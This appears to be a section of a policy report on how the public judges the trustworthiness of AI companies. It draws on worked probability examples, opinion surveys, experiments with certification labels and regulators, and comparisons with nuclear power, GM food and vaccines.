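In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 40 are careful, and 38 of those make the pledge. The other 60 are careless, and 54 of those make it too. Of the 92 companies that make the pledge, 38 are careful, or about 41%, so the pledge raises her belief that a company is careful by only about one percentage point.

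The same calculation works for other things a company might do. Each row starts again from 40%:

| What the company might do | Careful companies do it | Careless companies do it | Her belief if it does | Her belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a safety pledge | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| Accept outside inspection | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| Break a pledge | 20% | 60% | 18% | 57% |

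Accepting inspection is much stronger evidence that a company is careful than making a pledge, because careful companies accept inspection four times as often as careless ones. Companies still have a reason to sign pledges that earn them almost no trust, because when nearly everyone signs, the few that refuse look suspicious.

The 73% figure assumes that a careless company would struggle to pass the inspection. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) doubted that this is always true. Companies pay their own auditors and can talk to them before any official report exists. Bonuses often depend on getting the certificate, which gives staff a motive to do the bare minimum or even lie. If 60% of careless companies accepted inspection because they expected to pass, acceptance would raise the observer's belief only to 47%. *Outsider Oversight* surveys audits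 in finance, the environment and health and finds that their design varies widely, so a company that announces an "audit" has told the public little until it explains who chose the auditor and what the auditor could see.

If a law made every company accept inspection, the observer would learn nothing from a company's acceptance, because careful and careless companies would all have to accept. She could still learn from what the inspectors found. If the law made all companies take the same precautions, she would also have less need to guess which ones are careful.

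Companies also reveal their priorities through their ordinary conduct. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats stated commitments as one kind of signal and suggests that outsiders may do better to look for others, since they often lack the power to demand commitments and the expertise to judge them. Observers also have to consider what each signal is evidence of, because a company can be careful about some risks and careless about others. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 was strong evidence of its commitment to limits on weapons and surveillance, because refusing put much of its business at risk. It was weak evidence that Anthropic would pause development, and the company had loosened its promise to do so the same week.

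### Ability, goodwill and integrity

A parent who hires a childminder needs to believe that she knows first aid, cares about the child and will turn up when she said she would. She could do well on two of these and fail on the third. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided trustworthiness along similar lines. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises their three parts as ability (having the skills for the task), benevolence (goodwill) and integrity (keeping to principles that both sides accept). Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as accepting vulnerability to what someone else does, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

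If trust divides this way, AI companies can't win much of it by building better products. A more capable model is evidence of ability, but someone who doubts a company's goodwill may find its growing ability alarming. The division also implies that different failures need different repairs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could answer doubts about its ability with better safeguards. Better engineering would do little for a company that had dropped a promise, because people would doubt its integrity. Legal liability is attractive because it gives a company a selfish motive to be careful, so people need less faith in its goodwill.

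Surveys often mix questions about companies' goodwill with questions about their ability. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has a goodwill question, on whether people trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", and an ability question, on whether AI's creators can control all current and future versions of it. It averages the two answers with a third about trust in companies generally. Someone who thinks the companies mean well but can't control their models could get the same score as someone who thinks the opposite, although different things would reassure them.

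*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compares how a panel of American adults rated separate qualities of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. The panel rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences. This concern is about prudence more than honesty. The study covers scientists rather than companies, but it suggests that a developer won't reassure people just by insisting that it means well.

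### Why trust is easier to lose than to win

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that when people judged hypothetical news about a nuclear power plant, bad news lowered their trust more than good news raised it. He thought this was partly because failures are visible and specific, while safe operation gives people little to notice. People also tend to find bad news more believable. Distrust can sustain itself, because someone who avoids an organisation never sees it behave well.

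Some of this asymmetry needs no psychological explanation. In the worked example, a kept pledge raises the observer's belief that the company is careful from 40% to 57%, and a broken one lowers it to 18%. The gap grows when broken pledges are rare. Suppose careful companies break 2% of their pledges and careless ones break 20%. A kept pledge then raises her belief only to 45%, while a broken one lowers it to 6%, and the company would have to keep 12 more pledges to bring it back to 40%. Her reaction is fair because nearly every company keeps most of its pledges, which makes a breach unusually informative.

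Slovic's finding predicts that AI companies will get little credit for disasters that don't happen and a lot of blame for those that do. It also predicts that dropping a pledge will lower trust more than keeping one raises it. Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause is a poor test of the second prediction, because many people may never have heard of it. People who already distrust AI companies have little trust left to lose, so repeated polls may show little change even after a serious failure.

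One organisation's failure may also reduce trust in others. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, report interviews about AI projects in government. People from non-governmental organisations seemed to judge projects by well-known but unrelated breaches of trust, and gave little attention to each project's own safeguards. If the public judges AI companies in the same way, a careless developer's mistakes will reduce trust in careful developers too.

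### What assurances people ask for

Surveys suggest that Americans would rather rely on somebody outside the company than on its own word:

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Record, November–December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Top three ways to make sure AI is developed in humanity's interest | Legal liability for harm 47%, safety over growth 44%, independent watchdogs with real power 29%, slower development 27% |
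| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) | Who should test AI systems for safety before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Just Capital, 18 August 2026, 1,000 adults | Whether to pause or slow development so that people can evaluate each release more carefully | 72% in favour |

Anthropic (2026) paid for the first survey, which YouGov carried out, and used its announcement of the results to promote its policy proposals, including compulsory independent testing. This calls for caution, because a company that writes the list of answers can influence the result. But some results are awkward for Anthropic. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

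The 29% who chose watchdogs can be consistent with the 72% who wanted independent testing, because Anthropic let people choose only three actions, while Gallup evidently let them support several kinds of tester, since its figures add up to more than 100%. Vigers and Lall also report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that only 16% would let each company make its own rules, while 54% wanted rules from the government and 53% wanted rules that companies agree on together. Many Americans therefore accept a role for the industry, provided that a company doesn't both write its own rules and judge whether it has met them.

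In the August survey for Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. At least 17% supported a slowdown without expecting to trust the models more, perhaps because they wanted less risk. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, and the sample wasn't random, so the 55% is weak evidence that a real pause would raise trust.

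Respondents didn't agree on who should monitor AI safety. Twenty-three percent chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, 18% an industry coalition and 13% an international board of experts, while 20% weren't sure. (Just Capital attributes these figures to daily AI users, but it also says that 29% of daily users chose the coalition, so the figures must describe the whole sample.) An earlier survey of 2,000 adults found similar uncertainty. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at six or more out of ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any single institution.

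Support for compulsory rules is clearer. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, respondents preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22% (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar preference in seven countries. Participants chose between hypothetical sets of policies and generally favoured public rules over self-regulation by companies.

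Large American companies say little publicly about the AI issues that Americans care about most. In a March 2026 survey for Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*, 2,012 Americans ranked preventing harm and deception, keeping humans in charge and protecting personal data highest. In August, Just Capital looked for public statements on AI by 1,002 of the largest American companies. Only 10% had published a policy or principle on preventing harm, 14% on human oversight and 23% on personal data. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier developers, and publishing a policy doesn't show that a company follows it.

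### Experiments that vary the assurance

People may ask a company for an assurance, but getting one may not increase their trust in the company. Researchers can test this by giving different assurances to randomly chosen groups and measuring how much each group trusts the company.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade descriptions of invented AI companies. Each description combined five features, including how much the company explained about its technology and whose standards it followed. Companies that followed national industry standards scored 0.47 points higher on average than those that followed their own internal standards, and companies that followed international standards scored 0.62 points higher, so most of the benefit came from having any outside standard.

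Other features mattered more. Full explanations of the technology added 1.82 points. Goodwill, represented by thinking about the benefits to society and listening to customers, added 1.52. The ability to work in many complex environments added only 0.14, perhaps because participants assumed that the technology worked well enough for them. This fits the prediction that companies can't win much trust through performance alone.

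But the descriptions presented all these features as facts. Participants read that a company "adheres to" a standard, not that it claims to, so they never had to decide whether to believe the company. The experiment therefore measures what people value in a company when they know the truth about it, which they don't when they read a real pledge.

De Almeida and colleagues tested how certification labels affect trust in an AI system. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to invite to an interview. Some saw a label certifying it as trustworthy AI, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, the same label raised it by 2.06 points, and a label that also listed seven principles raised it by 2.63.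 The results of the two experiments differ so much that the size of the effect is uncertain, and both relied on volunteers, mostly young and living in Germany.

The third experiment, with 846 people recruited to represent the British population, found that seeing a labelled system lowered their trust in an unlabelled one. The worked example predicts this, since a company without a credential looks worse when others have one. Labels could pressure careless companies but could also harm a careful start-up that can't afford certification.

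*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that people had a stronger preference for labels, and that labels affected their trust more, when the stakes were high. Interviews in the same study suggested that labels relieved worries about personal data more than worries about how well a system performed. In *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a study by Thinks Strategy and Insight published by the British government, most participants accepted certification as a shortcut if the certifier was independent and expert. Expert checks weren't enough for self-driving cars, though, and many participants wanted to see other people use them first.

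Assurances from the organisation itself had much less effect in Belgium. Kleizen and colleagues told people about government AI projects, including one to detect tax fraud, then gave some of them extra information about legal supervision, explainable decisions, human checks or measures against discrimination. In two experiments, with 891 and 597 people, the extra information made little difference to trust. People's existing attitudes, especially their concern about privacy, predicted their trust far better. Everyone had read that independent experts were raising questions about privacy and data security, and the extra information contained only the government's own account of its safeguards. The results may differ from those for labels because nobody outside the government vouched for these safeguards, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

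The most direct comparison of law with company pledges comes from research on financial technology. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms* (2023) reports two experiments with 1,195 people. They trusted a firm less when the government replaced traditional regulation with alternatives that relied more on companies. But when people trusted the regulator, their trust in the firm rose even if the regulator relied on pledges. *Do Regulators' Democratic Qualities increase Willingness to Trust Companies?* (Maman, 2022) reports a related experiment with 1,984 people and an invented finance app. People trusted the company more when the regulator had several democratic qualities, because they trusted the regulator more.

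If the same is true of AI, a voluntary pledge should work better in Singapore, where most people trust the government to regulate AI, than in the United States, where most don't. An American company that wants people to believe its promises would have a selfish reason to support a competent regulator.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims seem more credible than self-reporting did. But people may pay more attention to the procedure than to the result. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues tested different descriptions of election audits on 2,000 Americans. How officials conducted the audit mattered much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. An AI company might therefore gain trust from a well-run audit with mediocre results.

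None of these experiments varied legal liability, the assurance respondents in Anthropic's survey chose most often. They also didn't track how people's trust changed after a real company kept or broke a promise.

### Nuclear power, modified food and vaccines

Other technologies have lost public trust. According to an opinion piece in IPS Journal, widespread opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster led Germany to shut down its nuclear power plants. The share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. The share of Americans who called vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The article argues that people can't judge the science themselves, so their trust depends on the institutions that develop and regulate a technology.

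The experiments on regulators support that argument, but the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had legislated for a phase-out in 2002, so the accident abroad alone doesn't explain public opposition to nuclear power there. A person who calls vaccines only "very important" may still think they are safe. The two figures for modified food may not be comparable, because fewer people call a food safe when a survey offers "don't know" as an answer.

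Nuclear power is the closest comparison with AI, since a rare accident at one company can make people everywhere fear the whole industry. But a nuclear operator needs a licence to start a reactor, whereas California's SB 53 lets a developer release a model without prior approval. AI companies' promises have often had to substitute for the work of inspectors, which a nuclear operator's promises only supplement.

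Genetically modified food and vaccines are worse comparisons, because scientists broadly agreed that those products were safe while much of the public disagreed. AI companies don't have that kind of support from experts. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 55% of AI experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. An AI company that blames public distrust on ignorance has to explain why so many experts share it.

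A vaccine stays the same after regulators approve it, whereas a developer can update a model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to tools that the testers never saw. People may therefore learn little about the current product from an old inspection. Individuals also have less control over whether AI affects them. A shopper can avoid genetically modified food, but someone who refuses to use ChatGPT may still lose her job to it, or have her medical records stolen in an attack by an AI system.

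### Trust in the right companies

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks, that people should aim to place their trust well, by trusting those who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. She therefore objects to making higher trust the goal.

In the worked example, an observer who trusted every company that made a pledge would trust 92 of the 100, and 54 of those would be careless. If she trusted only the companies that accepted inspection, she would trust 44, of which 12 would be careless. A pollster would report that trust had fallen by more than half, though far less of it would be misplaced. Better signals can still lead to mistakes, because she would wrongly distrust the eight careful companies that refused inspection.

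The labels in the experiments raised trust in MyJob, an invented system that nobody had inspected, and raised it further when they listed seven principles. The researchers had to use an invented system to run a fair test, but a company could probably get a similar benefit from a certificate that was easy to earn. A poll showing that people trusted certified companies more would make the certificate look like a success, even if those companies were no more trustworthy.

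Good conduct doesn't guarantee trust. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) cites research in which trustworthy systems still won little trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people judge AI on both morality and performance, and that their trust varies with the system, the person and the situation. A company may therefore have to show people different evidence depending on what they are trusting it to do.

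O'Neill doubted that more audits and more published information would help by themselves. Organisations can learn to satisfy the auditor instead of doing their job, and they can publish more documents than anyone has time to check. Her worry applies to AI companies that publish system cards hundreds of pages long. She preferred evidence that an ordinary person can judge, such as a shop letting customers return what they bought. This makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, much as the plumber's guarantee makes him vulnerable to his.

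An AI company can't offer a refund after a catastrophe, but it could make itself vulnerable earlier by letting inspectors publish their findings without its approval, or by agreeing in a contract that a named outsider can stop a release. Researchers could show people one company's good inspection record and another's bad one, and measure whether trust rises in the first company and falls in the second. A label that raised trust in both would fail O'Neill's test.
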